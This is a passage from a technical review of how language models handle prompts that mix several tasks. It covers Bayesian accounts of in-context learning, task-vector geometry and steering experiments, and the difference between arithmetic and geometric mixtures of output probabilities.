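Tamkin and colleagues showed people and models up to 20 examples one at a time, asking for a prediction before revealing each label. They compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, which guesses until the examples single out one task and is always right after that. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was significantly more accurate than the people. Every model still did considerably worse than the oracle, so the models learned from the examples less efficiently than a Bayesian learner could. Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples greatly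 improved the ordinary language models on new ambiguous tasks, but fine-tuning on unambiguous examples did not.

These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. As in Liu and colleagues' test of combined skills, accuracy also doesn't show how the models divided their probability within a forward pass.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, resolves this kind of ambiguity internally. They gave it ten examples of verbs with their past tense. Seven of the verbs, such as "put" and "spread", don't change in the past tense, so those examples also fit a copying task. The model still answered correctly 95% of the time, compared with 99% on ordinary past-tense prompts.

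This rules out a simple count that assigns the seven ambiguous examples to copying, because copying would then win seven to three. Both Bayesian learners would get the right answer. The ambiguous examples are equally probable under either task, so neither learner learns anything from them. From the three clear examples, the one-task learner gets odds of $99^3$, or nearly a million to one, for the past tense, and the fresh-draw learner gives the past tense a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.8.

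Bakalova and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their accuracy figure can't distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.99.

To see how the model reached its answers, they disabled attention links between selected positions by replacing what the links carried with values from a prompt of random words. They first kept only the links that combine each example's input with its output and the links that carry the results and the query to the final position. This parallel circuit scored 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts but only 56% when seven examples were ambiguous. Most of its wrong answers were copies of the query. Restoring some links between examples, and links involving the separators, raised the score on the ambiguous prompts to about 90%.

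Within that larger circuit, they changed the information that went from particular examples to the final position:

| Examples they changed | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous examples | A prompt with only ambiguous examples | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous examples | A prompt with only clear examples | 94% |
| The three clear examples | A prompt with only ambiguous examples | 2% |
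| The three clear examples | A prompt with only clear examples | 46% |

The three clear examples carry the information that decides the task. The replacements in the last row are also clear examples of the past tense, but they work less well because the model processed them without ambiguous examples nearby. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that ambiguous examples change how the model represents the clear ones, which allows the clear examples to override the misleading evidence for copying.

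A Bayesian learner that treated the examples as independent wouldn't need this step. It could assess each one separately and add up the log-likelihood ratios, with an ambiguous example contributing roughly zero. The parallel circuit has the links to do this, but ambiguous examples in that circuit appear to push the answer towards copying. Gemma-2 2B therefore seems to reach the same answer as a Bayesian learner by a different procedure. Each position in the model can draw only on earlier ones, so the order of the examples may also affect how well the procedure works.

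### The martingale objection

Order makes no difference to a Bayesian learner that regards the examples as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this to test the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Such a learner must have what they call the martingale property. If $Z_{1:n}$ are the first $n$ examples, then for every $k$

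$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

The learner's prediction for the next example must equal its prediction for any later one. Examples that the learner generates in between add no new information, so on average they can't change its prediction.

The fresh-draw learner shows how this works. After six A-examples and four B-examples, it gives A a probability of 7/12. If it generates an A and adds it to the list, the next probability of A is 8/13. If it generates a B, the next probability is 7/13. The average is

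$$\frac{7}{12} \times \frac{8}{13} + \frac{5}{12} \times \frac{7}{13} = \frac{7}{12}.$$

A model whose average moved away from 7/12 would be using its own guesses as evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

They tested six models, including Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they used GPT-4 only in some experiments. In one test, the prompt contained 50 simulated coin flips and the model generated more. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every tested model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on short records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

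Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate with more data. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to that rate. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

A model that only approximates Bayesian inference should sometimes deviate from it. Falck and colleagues note that if a model has a small chance $p$ of deviating at each step, the chance of at least one deviation in $m$ steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p$ at 1%, this is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Failures over long runs are therefore weak evidence about a single forward pass, which is where task superposition occurs. Failures over shorter runs are harder to dismiss, but the test data were small and artificial, and none of the experiments mixed examples of different tasks.

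A perfectly Bayesian model can also fail the test, because the martingale property is required only when the examples are exchangeable. In Xie and colleagues' account, training documents come from hidden Markov models, random processes in which each step depends on the one before. A Bayesian learner trained on such documents would have reason to pay attention to order, even in a prompt with shuffled examples. The results of Falck and colleagues therefore count against Bayesian inference over exchangeable examples, but they do not rule out other forms of Bayesian inference.

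Wurgaft and colleagues also defend a Bayesian reading, but against a different criticism. Some researchers had called models non-Bayesian for behaving like the generalizing predictor, which isn't optimal for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same behaviour is optimal under a broader prior or for a learner that prefers simple solutions. This doesn't answer the martingale objection, because a learner that treats the examples as exchangeable has the martingale property whatever its prior. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests for each task whether a model's behaviour is Bayesian, by comparing its predictions before and after it receives examples with those of Bayesian inference.

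The one-task learner and the fresh-draw learner both have the martingale property, so the objection doesn't help to choose between the two readings of a mixture. The learners differ in how strongly one answer affects the next. After five examples of each task, both give A's answer a probability of 0.5. One more A-example moves the one-task learner with 1% slips to 0.98, but moves the fresh-draw learner only to 7/13, about 0.54. Falck and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that it takes a series of predictions, rather than a single one, to tell how much of a learner's uncertainty more data would remove.

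## Internal states that lie between tasks

The one-task learner and the fresh-draw learner describe a model's predictions, which many different networks could produce. Suppose a model gives "Rome" and "Italian" a probability of 0.5 each. Its middle layers might represent the country-to-capital task and the country-to-language task with equal weight. They might instead represent one task, "give the capital or the language at random", whose direction in the residual stream is unrelated to the directions for capitals and languages. Or the network might raise the probability of any token that is linked to Italy and resembles an earlier answer, without representing tasks at all. All three networks would give the same output, so an output split between the answers to several tasks doesn't show that the network represented those tasks.

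Researchers can look for the candidate tasks by recording activations. If the state from a mixed prompt lies between the states from single-task prompts, the network holds something that looks like a mixture, but later layers may not use it. To test this, researchers overwrite the state and check whether the output changes to match. A successful intervention shows that such a state can produce an output spread across several tasks, but in an ordinary run the output may still depend on other information.

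### Mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B

Xiong and colleagues tried both approaches on Llama-3 8B, with two sets of three tasks. In one set, the model had to copy the first number in a prompt like "91@83=", copy the second number, or add them. In the other, it had to write a two-digit number in French, German or Italian. They extracted task vectors from prompts with examples of one task or various mixtures of tasks, then plotted all the vectors in two dimensions.

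The vectors from mixed prompts lay between the single-task vectors, at positions that corresponded to the mix of examples. A prompt with equal numbers of examples from all three tasks gave a vector roughly in the centre, and a prompt with examples from only two tasks gave one roughly on the line between those two tasks' vectors. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model combines task vectors internally.

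The plot shows less than it seems to because its axes come from linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. A state in Llama-3 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, and the plot reduces them to the two combinations that best distinguish the tasks. If mixed prompts also moved the state in a direction specific to them, such as one that marked the list as mixed, the plot could hide that movement completely. A point in the centre could therefore be a true average of three task vectors or a quite different vector that projects to the same place.

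For the intervention, Xiong and colleagues made their own mixtures. They took the vectors for copying the first and second numbers and formed a convex combination, which is a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one:

$$V_\lambda = \lambda \, V_{\text{copy first}} + (1-\lambda)\, V_{\text{copy second}}.$$

They inserted $V_\lambda$ into prompts that contained a query but no examples, using 100 queries for each value of $\lambda$. They did the same with the vectors for German and Italian. In both cases the model assigned probability to both tasks' answers, and the balance shifted as they varied $\lambda$.

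Inserted vectors put more probability on irrelevant outputs than real mixed prompts did, and the probabilities of the two answers depended less linearly on $\lambda$. For German and Italian, irrelevant outputs together got a large share of the probability, although the two correct answers were still the most probable in most cases. Xiong and colleagues say that convex combinations are sufficient to produce task superposition but don't fully explain it.

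Some of the irrelevant output probably has causes other than mixing. Hendel and colleagues found that a vector for a single task gives lower accuracy than the examples themselves, so a mixture of two such vectors should lose some accuracy too. The curve may also bend because averaging activations is not the same as averaging probabilities. In a real mixed prompt, the layers after the insertion point can still attend to the examples, whereas in a prompt with only a query they have access only to the query and the inserted vector.

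### A network built by hand

The network that Xiong and colleagues constructed by hand has seven layers and weights each task's answer by that task's share of the examples. For $K$ tasks, every attention layer has $K$ heads, which carry out different tasks in parallel. To check whether an example fits a task, the network adds up the absolute differences between the task's output and the example's answer, and simple threshold units count a total near zero as a match. The vectors can be quite small because their dimension grows only with the size of the inputs plus the logarithm of the prompt's length.

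The construction shows that a single forward pass can have the capacity to carry out several tasks, but it provides little evidence about Llama-3 8B. It is built for a fixed list of tasks and includes components for each one. A pretrained model can do far more tasks than it has heads in a layer, so it can't reserve one head per layer for each task.

The construction also mixes tasks at a later stage, computing every task's answer and then weighting the answers. When Xiong and colleagues inserted $V_\lambda$, they mixed the task representations before the model had computed any answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that blending task vectors would work, and the insertion experiment doesn't show that Llama-3 8B uses anything like the construction.

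### Dice, regression and Markov chains

Even if a mixed prompt produces a state that is a weighted average of task vectors, it's hard to know what the weights should be in a pretrained model, because nobody can calculate the correct task posterior for its training text. Yan and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the posterior exactly. Each sequence came from one hidden source, which played the role of the task.

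In the dice experiment, the source was a loaded die with its own probabilities for the six faces. The model received a series of rolls and had to predict the next one. In the regression experiment, the source was a set of six coefficients. The model received lists of six numbers, each followed by their weighted sum plus noise, and had to predict the sum for a new list. In the third experiment, the source was a Markov chain over six symbols, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. The dice and Markov models had six layers and the regression model had 16. For the main measurements, each model had three possible sources.

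Yan and colleagues measure each task vector $\theta_k$ from the average over all tasks, and propose that the state at position $t$ is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current token $s_t$, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. With three tasks, the task vectors are the corners of a triangle, and the weights give the state's position inside it. A state near a corner represents confidence in one task, and a state in the centre represents complete uncertainty among the three.

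For example, suppose that one of three equally likely dice is being rolled, that the dice land on six with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and that the first two rolls are sixes. The likelihoods are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.78, 0.19 and 0.03. If the weights match the posterior, the state should be well over halfway from the centre to the first die's corner. The predicted probability of another six is the average of the three dice's probabilities, weighted by the posteriors, which is about 0.44.

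Yan and colleagues break this picture down into four properties, P0 to P3. P3 is the strongest. It implies P2, and it also implies P1 and P0 once the sequence is long enough to identify the task.

| Property | What it requires of the internal state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P0, stability | After a long sequence, the state depends only on the task and the current token | At most about 8% of the variance remained unexplained in the layers measured |
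| P1, decoupling | The task and the token each add a vector of their own | Held in most layers, but in the last two layers of the Markov model 42% and 51% of the explained variance came from the task and token interacting |
| P2, interpolation | While the task is still unclear, the state contains a convex combination of task vectors | The fit explained nearly all the variance in most layers and positions, but only 60% and 52% in the last two layers of the Markov model |
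| P3, posterior alignment | The weights in the combination match the task posterior | The weights closely followed the exact posterior in all three experiments |

The exceptions in the late layers of the Markov model make sense because the next symbol depends jointly on the chain and the current symbol, so the model has to combine the two before predicting. A sum of one vector for the chain and another for the symbol is useful only up to that point. Yan and colleagues limit their claims to a band of middle layers, which they chose because the task vectors fit best there. The results don't show how the model represents the tasks in its last layers.

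They also prove that a state with all four properties contains enough information for a correct Bayesian prediction. Under some technical conditions, two more transformer blocks can compute the prediction from it to any desired accuracy. The first block looks up each task's probabilities for the next token and averages them using the task weights, which takes 18 hidden units for three six-sided dice. The second takes the logarithms of these averages, because the final softmax exponentiates its inputs. No step selects a task, so every task keeps its weight until the output. Like the seven-layer construction, however, the proof shows only that such blocks could exist.

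### Setting the weights by hand

Weights that follow the posterior could still be a by-product that later layers do not use. Yan and colleagues tested this by choosing new weights at random and moving the state to the corresponding point in the triangle. At every position, they replaced only the part of the state in the plane of the task vectors. They compared the output with the correct mixture of the three tasks' predictions for the new weights, using the unsteered model as a baseline.

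The mismatch fell in all three experiments. The KL divergence dropped from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice model and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov model. The root-mean-square error for regression dropped from 2.8 to 1.1.

The unsteered model is an easy baseline to beat, because its output reflects the real sequence and is unrelated to the random weights. A steered model could beat it without blending tasks, by switching entirely to whichever task had the largest weight. A rough calculation suggests that always doing so would reduce the average squared error to one third of the baseline. This assumes that the unsteered model had settled on one of the three tasks, that the tasks were equally different from one another, that every set of weights was equally likely, and that the error grew with the square of the distance from the correct mixture.

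| Experiment | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Heaviest task only, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Regression | Root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The steered models did better than this in every case, which suggests that they blended the tasks. The regression result is the clearest. For the dice and Markov models, the margin is small enough that different assumptions could remove it.

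Yan and colleagues also checked that the corners of the triangle matter, not just the plane they lie in. Steering failed when they swapped the corners' labels or rotated the triangle within its plane, with a divergence between 0.14 and 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the correct corners.

### Rolling two dice in one sequence

Every sequence in these tests came from a single source, so an in-between state reflects uncertainty about which source produced the sequence, as with an ambiguous prompt. A mixed prompt is more like a sequence in which someone picks one of two dice at random before every roll. Those rolls follow probabilities halfway between those of the two dice, which are unfamiliar to a model that has learned only the original dice.

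Yan and colleagues studied unfamiliar sources, though they did not frame them as mixtures. They trained models on sequences of which 90% came from three common tasks and the rest from up to 1,024 rare ones. When there were few rare tasks, the models treated a sequence from a new task as if it came from a task they knew. As the number of rare tasks grew, the models increasingly estimated the new task from the sequence itself, for instance by counting how often each face had come up. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same broad shift from memorizing to generalizing.

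The two ways of predicting relied on different parts of the internal state. In models with many rare tasks, the states for unfamiliar sequences were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the three common task vectors. Yan and colleagues subtracted one part of the state at a time and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost. At a loss of 100%, the context no longer helped, and above 100%, the model did even worse.

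| Experiment | Part subtracted | Loss on common tasks | Loss on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Plane of the task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Perpendicular directions | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Plane of the task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Perpendicular directions | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Plane of the task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Perpendicular directions | 3% | 85% |

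They found the perpendicular directions by searching for those that mattered most on rare tasks. Subtracting random directions instead had almost no effect.

If language models work similarly, a mixed prompt could put the state between the vectors of the tasks the model recognizes, or the model could represent the mixed rule as a new task, with a state outside the triangle. Xiong and colleagues' plot can't distinguish these possibilities because it shows only the directions that separate the known tasks. A simple test would be to measure how much of a mixed-prompt state lies outside the plane of the task vectors.

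### A language of brackets

The triangle also depends on the type of sequence. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues used a string of 20 balanced brackets, like a longer version of "(()())", as the hidden source. They scattered the brackets among random background symbols but kept them in order. To predict a closing bracket, the model had to keep track of brackets that might have appeared much earlier.

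The model learned to do this almost perfectly, but P0 failed. At positions that required matching distant brackets, the hidden string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variance in the state. The model had stored the whole sequence of brackets so far. The number of brackets still open left 58–84% of the variance unexplained, whereas the full sequence left about 3%.

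A researcher could still average the states for one bracket string and call the result a task vector, but the average would describe any single state poorly because the states never settle near a common point. The method worked when each symbol depended on a fixed number of earlier symbols, up to ten, the most that Yan and colleagues tested. They leave open which kinds of natural text can be summarized so compactly. The short word-to-word tasks in most task-vector research may be unusually favourable cases.

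### Pretrained models and personas

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks such as translating English into French and finding antonyms. With more examples, the state moved towards the corner for the correct task. When they applied an unnatural transformation to the words or the answers, the states stayed nearly perpendicular to the plane of the familiar tasks. Gemma-3 4B did not follow the usual pattern across layers.

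Yan and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with personas in place of tasks, using a setup from Bigelow and colleagues' work on how a model's beliefs change within a prompt. Each prompt contained up to 128 statements by one of three personas, followed by "Another statement about myself:". They built a vector for each persona from separate statements, then expressed the model's state at the end of the prompt as a weighted combination of the three vectors.

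With no statements, each persona had a weight of one third. After 128 statements, the correct persona's weight rose to 0.95 and the others fell almost to zero. Equal weights are expected at the start, since a prompt without statements is the same for all three personas, but the gradual rise means that the state passes through intermediate points as evidence builds up. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly.

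This resembles P3, but Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative because there is no exact posterior to compare the weights with. All the statements in a prompt came from one persona, so the experiment shows uncertainty about a single persona being resolved over a long prompt. It doesn't show what would happen if two personas took turns.

Yan and colleagues describe all their evidence from pretrained models as observational, since they steered only the small models. Xiong and colleagues' insertion experiment on Llama-3 8B partly fills this gap, but it put combinations into prompts without examples. The closest equivalent to steering the dice model would be to change the weights in a state that the model had formed from a mixed prompt, which the experiment didn't do.

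### How examples add up to a function vector

Wang and colleagues found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its individual examples, which may explain how an internal state comes to lie between tasks. To get the vector for one example, they blocked the final position from attending to all the other examples. They then looked for a single set of weights, one for each example's place in the prompt, that would reconstruct the full vectors of many different prompts.

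In Gemma-2 2B, the reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular) and explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. When Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed vectors to prompts without examples, the vectors recovered most of the accuracy that the real ones gave.

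This result does not follow simply from the fact that an attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum. The head's weights normally depend on the whole prompt, and blocking some examples could change them completely, so Wang and colleagues had no guarantee that one fixed set of weights would work across prompts.

They also ran two null tests to see how well the method worked without the right examples. In one, they randomly reordered and flipped the dimensions of the example vectors, which kept the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but destroyed their alignment with the full vector. The cosine similarity fell almost to zero. In the other, they used example vectors from the wrong prompts. The similarity was still about 0.80–0.85 in many cases, and the reconstruction explained 70–80% of the variance.

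So most of the match doesn't depend on the particular examples in a prompt. Any example of converting countries to capitals seems to contribute much the same vector. This weakens the claim that the method captures what is distinctive about each example, but it is helpful for understanding task superposition, because a sum over a mixed prompt would then contain a recognizable contribution from each task.

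The weights suggest that an example's position matters. For country-to-capital prompts with five examples, the weights in Gemma-2 2B were 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18. If they stayed the same in a prompt with three examples of one task and two of another, the second task would have 40% of the examples but between 32% and 52% of the total weight, depending on where its two examples appeared. This might be one reason output probabilities don't exactly match the proportions of examples.

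The weights also depend on what the examples contain. Wang and colleagues tested ambiguous prompts in which one example in three clearly identified the task, such as "make: made" among examples like "let: let". In the intact model, the clear examples received 61% of the attention that the function-vector heads gave to examples. That share fell to 32% when the examples could not exchange information. This fits Bakalova and colleagues' finding that passing information between examples helps especially when a prompt is ambiguous. Some of the less informative examples had slightly negative weights, so the sum isn't always a convex combination.

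Wang and colleagues did not test prompts with clear examples of conflicting tasks. They suggest that their result may help explain task superposition, because the heads that form the function vector add up contributions from the examples and don't obviously select one. They also note that competition could still occur elsewhere in the model, including in the later layers that carry out the task.

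### What a single vector leaves out

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that such sums arise because an inserted task vector acts like one example, formed as a weighted combination of all the examples in the original prompt. The researchers derived this for simplified transformers that solve regression problems using linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights. When each example includes an arrow between its input and output, the arrow positions collect weighted sums of the examples. The weights of small trained models closely matched the predicted structure.

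The theory also predicts a limit. If the combined example has input $x'$ and output $y'$, the simplified transformer's answer to a query $x$ is proportional to

$$y'\,(x' \cdot x).$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so every answer is a multiple of $y'$. In a task that swaps lower-case and capital letters, the vectors for "a" and "A" would therefore both have to be multiples of $y'$, and the swap would work in both directions only if the two vectors were identical or exact opposites.

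In tests of such two-way tasks with ten examples, Llama-7B swapped upper and lower case with 100% accuracy given the full prompt but only 55% given an inserted vector. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. Vectors for each direction alone gave 91% and 99%. For translating words between English and Italian in both directions, accuracy was 70% with the full prompt and 47% with the vector. The exceptions were copying and antonyms, which are consistent with the theory if antonyms have roughly opposite vectors.

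Taken literally, though, the formula would rule out many ordinary tasks too. In the task of naming a country's capital, for example, the vectors for Paris, Tokyo and Lima are not all multiples of one another. Yet task vectors handle such tasks well in real models. A pretrained model already stores the capitals, so the vector presumably only has to indicate which kind of fact to retrieve. The linear theory has no equivalent of that stored knowledge, and the researchers say it may not fully describe in-context learning.

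The comparison with one example is also imperfect. In Llama-13B, an inserted vector gave 85% accuracy on a group of grammatical tasks, compared with 56% for one real example in the prompt. On factual knowledge the two were nearly equal, at 69% for the vector and 70% for the example. The vector may do better on grammatical tasks because it combines many examples and is more representative than any one of them, but that would still make it more useful than a typical example.

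A prompt for swapping case contains examples of two simpler tasks, and the query determines which one applies. Each query has only one correct answer, so this is not task superposition. The inserted vector seems to preserve both tasks but lose the rule for choosing between them. With the full prompt, the model can still use the examples to make that choice. The same loss could partly explain why Xiong and colleagues got cleaner results from real mixed prompts than from combined vectors.

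## Averaging activations and averaging probabilities

Inserting averaged task vectors into Llama-3 8B produced more irrelevant output than real mixed prompts did. This may be because averaging a network's activations can favour different answers than averaging its output probabilities does.

"Blended behaviour" can mean three things. A model can alternate, giving one task's answer on some samples and the other's on the rest. It can compromise, giving an answer that is the best for neither task but acceptable for both. Or it can compose the tasks, for example by adding two numbers and then translating the sum into French.

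Composing two tasks takes more than averaging their outputs. If neither addition nor translation alone gives "cent soixante-quatorze" much probability as the answer to 91 + 83, no average of the two outputs will either. The network has to calculate the sum before it can translate it. Xiong and colleagues describe their models as composing addition and translation, but the "91+83" prompt already contained sums written out in French, so the model had examples of the combined task. A stricter test would mix examples of sums in digits with examples of numbers translated into French, then ask for a sum.

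Alternation and compromise do correspond to two ways of averaging probabilities.

### Arithmetic and geometric mixtures

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that task $k$ gives to answer $x$, and let $w_k$ be the task's weight. An arithmetic mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities. A geometric mixture is the weighted average of their logarithms, turned back into probabilities and rescaled to sum to one:

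$$P_{\text{arith}}(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x), \qquad P_{\text{geo}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k p_k(x)^{w_k}.$$

Here $Z$ is the total before rescaling. Suppose the query is Italy, task A asks for the capital and task B for the main language. Each task also leaves a little probability on repeating the country's name. With equal weights, the mixtures are:

| Answer | Task A | Task B | Arithmetic mixture | Geometric mixture |
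|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.385 |
| Italian | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.385 |
| Italy | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.230 |

For the geometric mixture, "Rome" and "Italian" each start with $\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.02}$, or about 0.134, and "Italy" starts with 0.08. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.348, gives the last column. The probability of "Italy", the compromise answer, nearly triples, although neither task favours it.

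This happens because "Rome" is unlikely under task B and "Italian" is equally unlikely under task A, so both lose most of their probability. If each task gave 0.919 to its own answer and only 0.001 to the other's, "Italy" would reach 0.57 and become the most probable answer. The effect also depends on how much probability each task gives "Italy". If each gave it only 0.001 and gave its own answer 0.979, the geometric mixture would raise "Italy" only to about 0.004.

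*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains the two rules in terms of sampling. Sampling from an arithmetic mixture is like picking a task at random and then sampling from its distribution. Sampling from a product of distributions is like drawing from all of them at once and keeping the result only if the draws match. For the two tasks here, the product gives "Rome" and "Italian" 0.42 each and "Italy" 0.15. The equal geometric mixture takes the square roots of those numbers and rescales them, which flattens the distribution and raises "Italy" further.

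The two mixtures also minimise the average KL divergence in opposite directions. The geometric mixture has the lowest possible average $KL(\text{mixture}\,\|\,\text{task})$, which is large when the mixture gives high probability to an output that is unlikely under a task. In the example, this average is 1.05 for the geometric mixture and 1.13 for the arithmetic one. The arithmetic mixture has the lowest possible average $KL(\text{task}\,\|\,\text{mixture})$, which is large when the mixture gives low probability to an output that is likely under a task. This average is 0.54 for the arithmetic mixture and 0.62 for the geometric one.

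### Combining the outputs of several models

Researchers who combine language models choose between the same two rules. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the conventional method, in which each model produces its own next-token distribution and the next token comes from the weighted average of these distributions. This average is an arithmetic mixture.

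*When to Ensemble* (2025) uses the geometric mean as one way to sharpen a combined distribution that is too flat, because this mean penalises tokens to which any one model gives low probability. In the Rome example, however, the geometric mixture was the flatter of the two. The results differ because models that work on the same question often agree on a good answer, and the geometric mixture concentrates on it, while the two geography tasks agree only on "Italy".

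*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for combining the predictions of two prompts given to one model, or of two models given the same prompt. The experiments used three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as school mathematics, database queries and sorting words. Rules that give more weight to outputs both predictions rate as likely, including the geometric mixture, consistently did better than methods that average token probabilities. Combining predictions brought no comparable improvement on multiple-choice questions.

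Part of this has a mathematical explanation. If the mixture covers whole answers, an arithmetic mixture's accuracy is the weighted average of its components' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the better component. A geometric mixture can be more accurate than either component. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.5. The first gives 0.49 to wrong answer A and 0.01 to wrong answer B, and the second does the reverse. The arithmetic mixture gives the right answer 0.5, and the geometric mixture gives it 0.78 because the models agree on it. With mixed tasks, however, there may be no answer that is right under every task, and the geometric mixture then promotes answers that are right under none of them but have some probability under all of them.

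Answers longer than one token complicate the comparison. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions probable under both. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities one token at a time, and rescaling at each step, gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", compared with multiplying the probabilities of complete answers. The word "a" is a plausible next token after either prompt, even if few of the complete answers that begin with it are probable.

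They then scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores correlated at 0.96 with the products for complete answers, but at only 0.09 with the token-by-token products. A network that mixed tasks geometrically in each forward pass would work token by token, so it could favour vague openings that suit both tasks.

In all this work, researchers combine already computed probability distributions using a formula they choose. The results show what each kind of mixture does, but not which kind a single network produces when several tasks are active inside it.

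### Averaging just before the output

At the very end of the forward pass, the answer follows from algebra. Let $h_A$ be the final vector when the model does task A, $h_B$ the final vector when it does task B, and $W$ the unembedding matrix that turns a final vector into logits. Because $W$ is linear,

$$W\big(\lambda h_A + (1-\lambda) h_B\big) = \lambda\, W h_A + (1-\lambda)\, W h_B.$$

Averaging the vectors therefore averages the logits. Each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, which the softmax cancels. The softmax then exponentiates the weighted average of the log-probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives a geometric mixture with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

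Most transformers also normalise the final vector before multiplying it by $W$. If researchers average the vectors before this step, the result is usually shorter than the originals, so normalising it scales up the logits. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the factor is about 1.41. In the Rome example, this would lower the probability of "Italy" from 0.23 to 0.19, which is still more than twice its probability under either task.

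Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, showed the effect in a language model. They moved in a straight line between the final vectors of two contexts, one associated with "Paris" and the other with "Berlin". Near the midpoint, both city names became less probable, and words that fit either context, such as "the" and "called", became more probable. The same happened in a model that matches text to images. Halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image of a black-and-white dog was much more probable than at either end. Park and colleagues compare this to a logical AND, and the arithmetic mixture to an OR.

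To get the OR, they instead averaged all the tokens' unembedding vectors for each context, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and moved in a straight line between the two averages. The corresponding final vectors follow a curve. This gives the arithmetic mixture if the model can output it, and otherwise the closest distribution it can output, as measured by $KL(\text{mixture}\,\|\,\text{output})$. A model with a few thousand dimensions and a much larger vocabulary can't output every possible distribution.

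Moving activations in a straight line doesn't always push much probability onto other words. When Park and colleagues steered a model from one form of a word to another, adding the difference between the average final vectors for the two forms often kept the probability within the intended pairs. They tested only the final layer and left open how far the same geometry applies to earlier layers.

### Averaging in the middle layers

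Researchers usually insert task vectors earlier, where the network may not yet have computed "Rome" or "Italian". The remaining layers have to produce the answer, and they are not linear, because feed-forward units have thresholds and attention uses its own softmax. These layers could turn a small difference in task weights into a clear choice of one task. They could also produce something close to either mixture, or work badly because the averaged vector is unlike anything they received in training.

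To output the arithmetic mixture, a network must average the tasks' probabilities before taking logarithms. In the Rome example, this order gives logits of −0.78 each for "Rome" and "Italian" and −2.53 for "Italy". Taking logarithms before averaging gives −2.01 and −2.53. The difference between "Rome" and "Italy" shrinks from 1.75 to 0.52, so the softmax gives "Italy" more probability.

The two extra transformer blocks in Yan and colleagues' proof do the calculation in the right order. The proof requires these conditions:

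- The network has no layer normalisation.
- Their formula for the internal state holds exactly, with the task posterior as the weights.
- One fixed linear operation can remove the formula's average state at every position without changing the task or token vectors.
- The task and token vectors are linearly independent, so there must be at least as many dimensions as tasks and tokens combined.
- Every task gives every possible next token at least some fixed minimum probability, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

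The first block has one hidden unit for each combination of a task and a current token. The unit for task $i$ and token $j$ calculates

$$\max(0,\; w_i + m_j - 1),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the current token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the token matches, the result is $w_i$. If it doesn't, $w_i - 1$ can't be above zero, so the unit outputs zero. Each unit's output then multiplies the next-token probabilities for its task and token. Adding up the results gives the arithmetic mixture.

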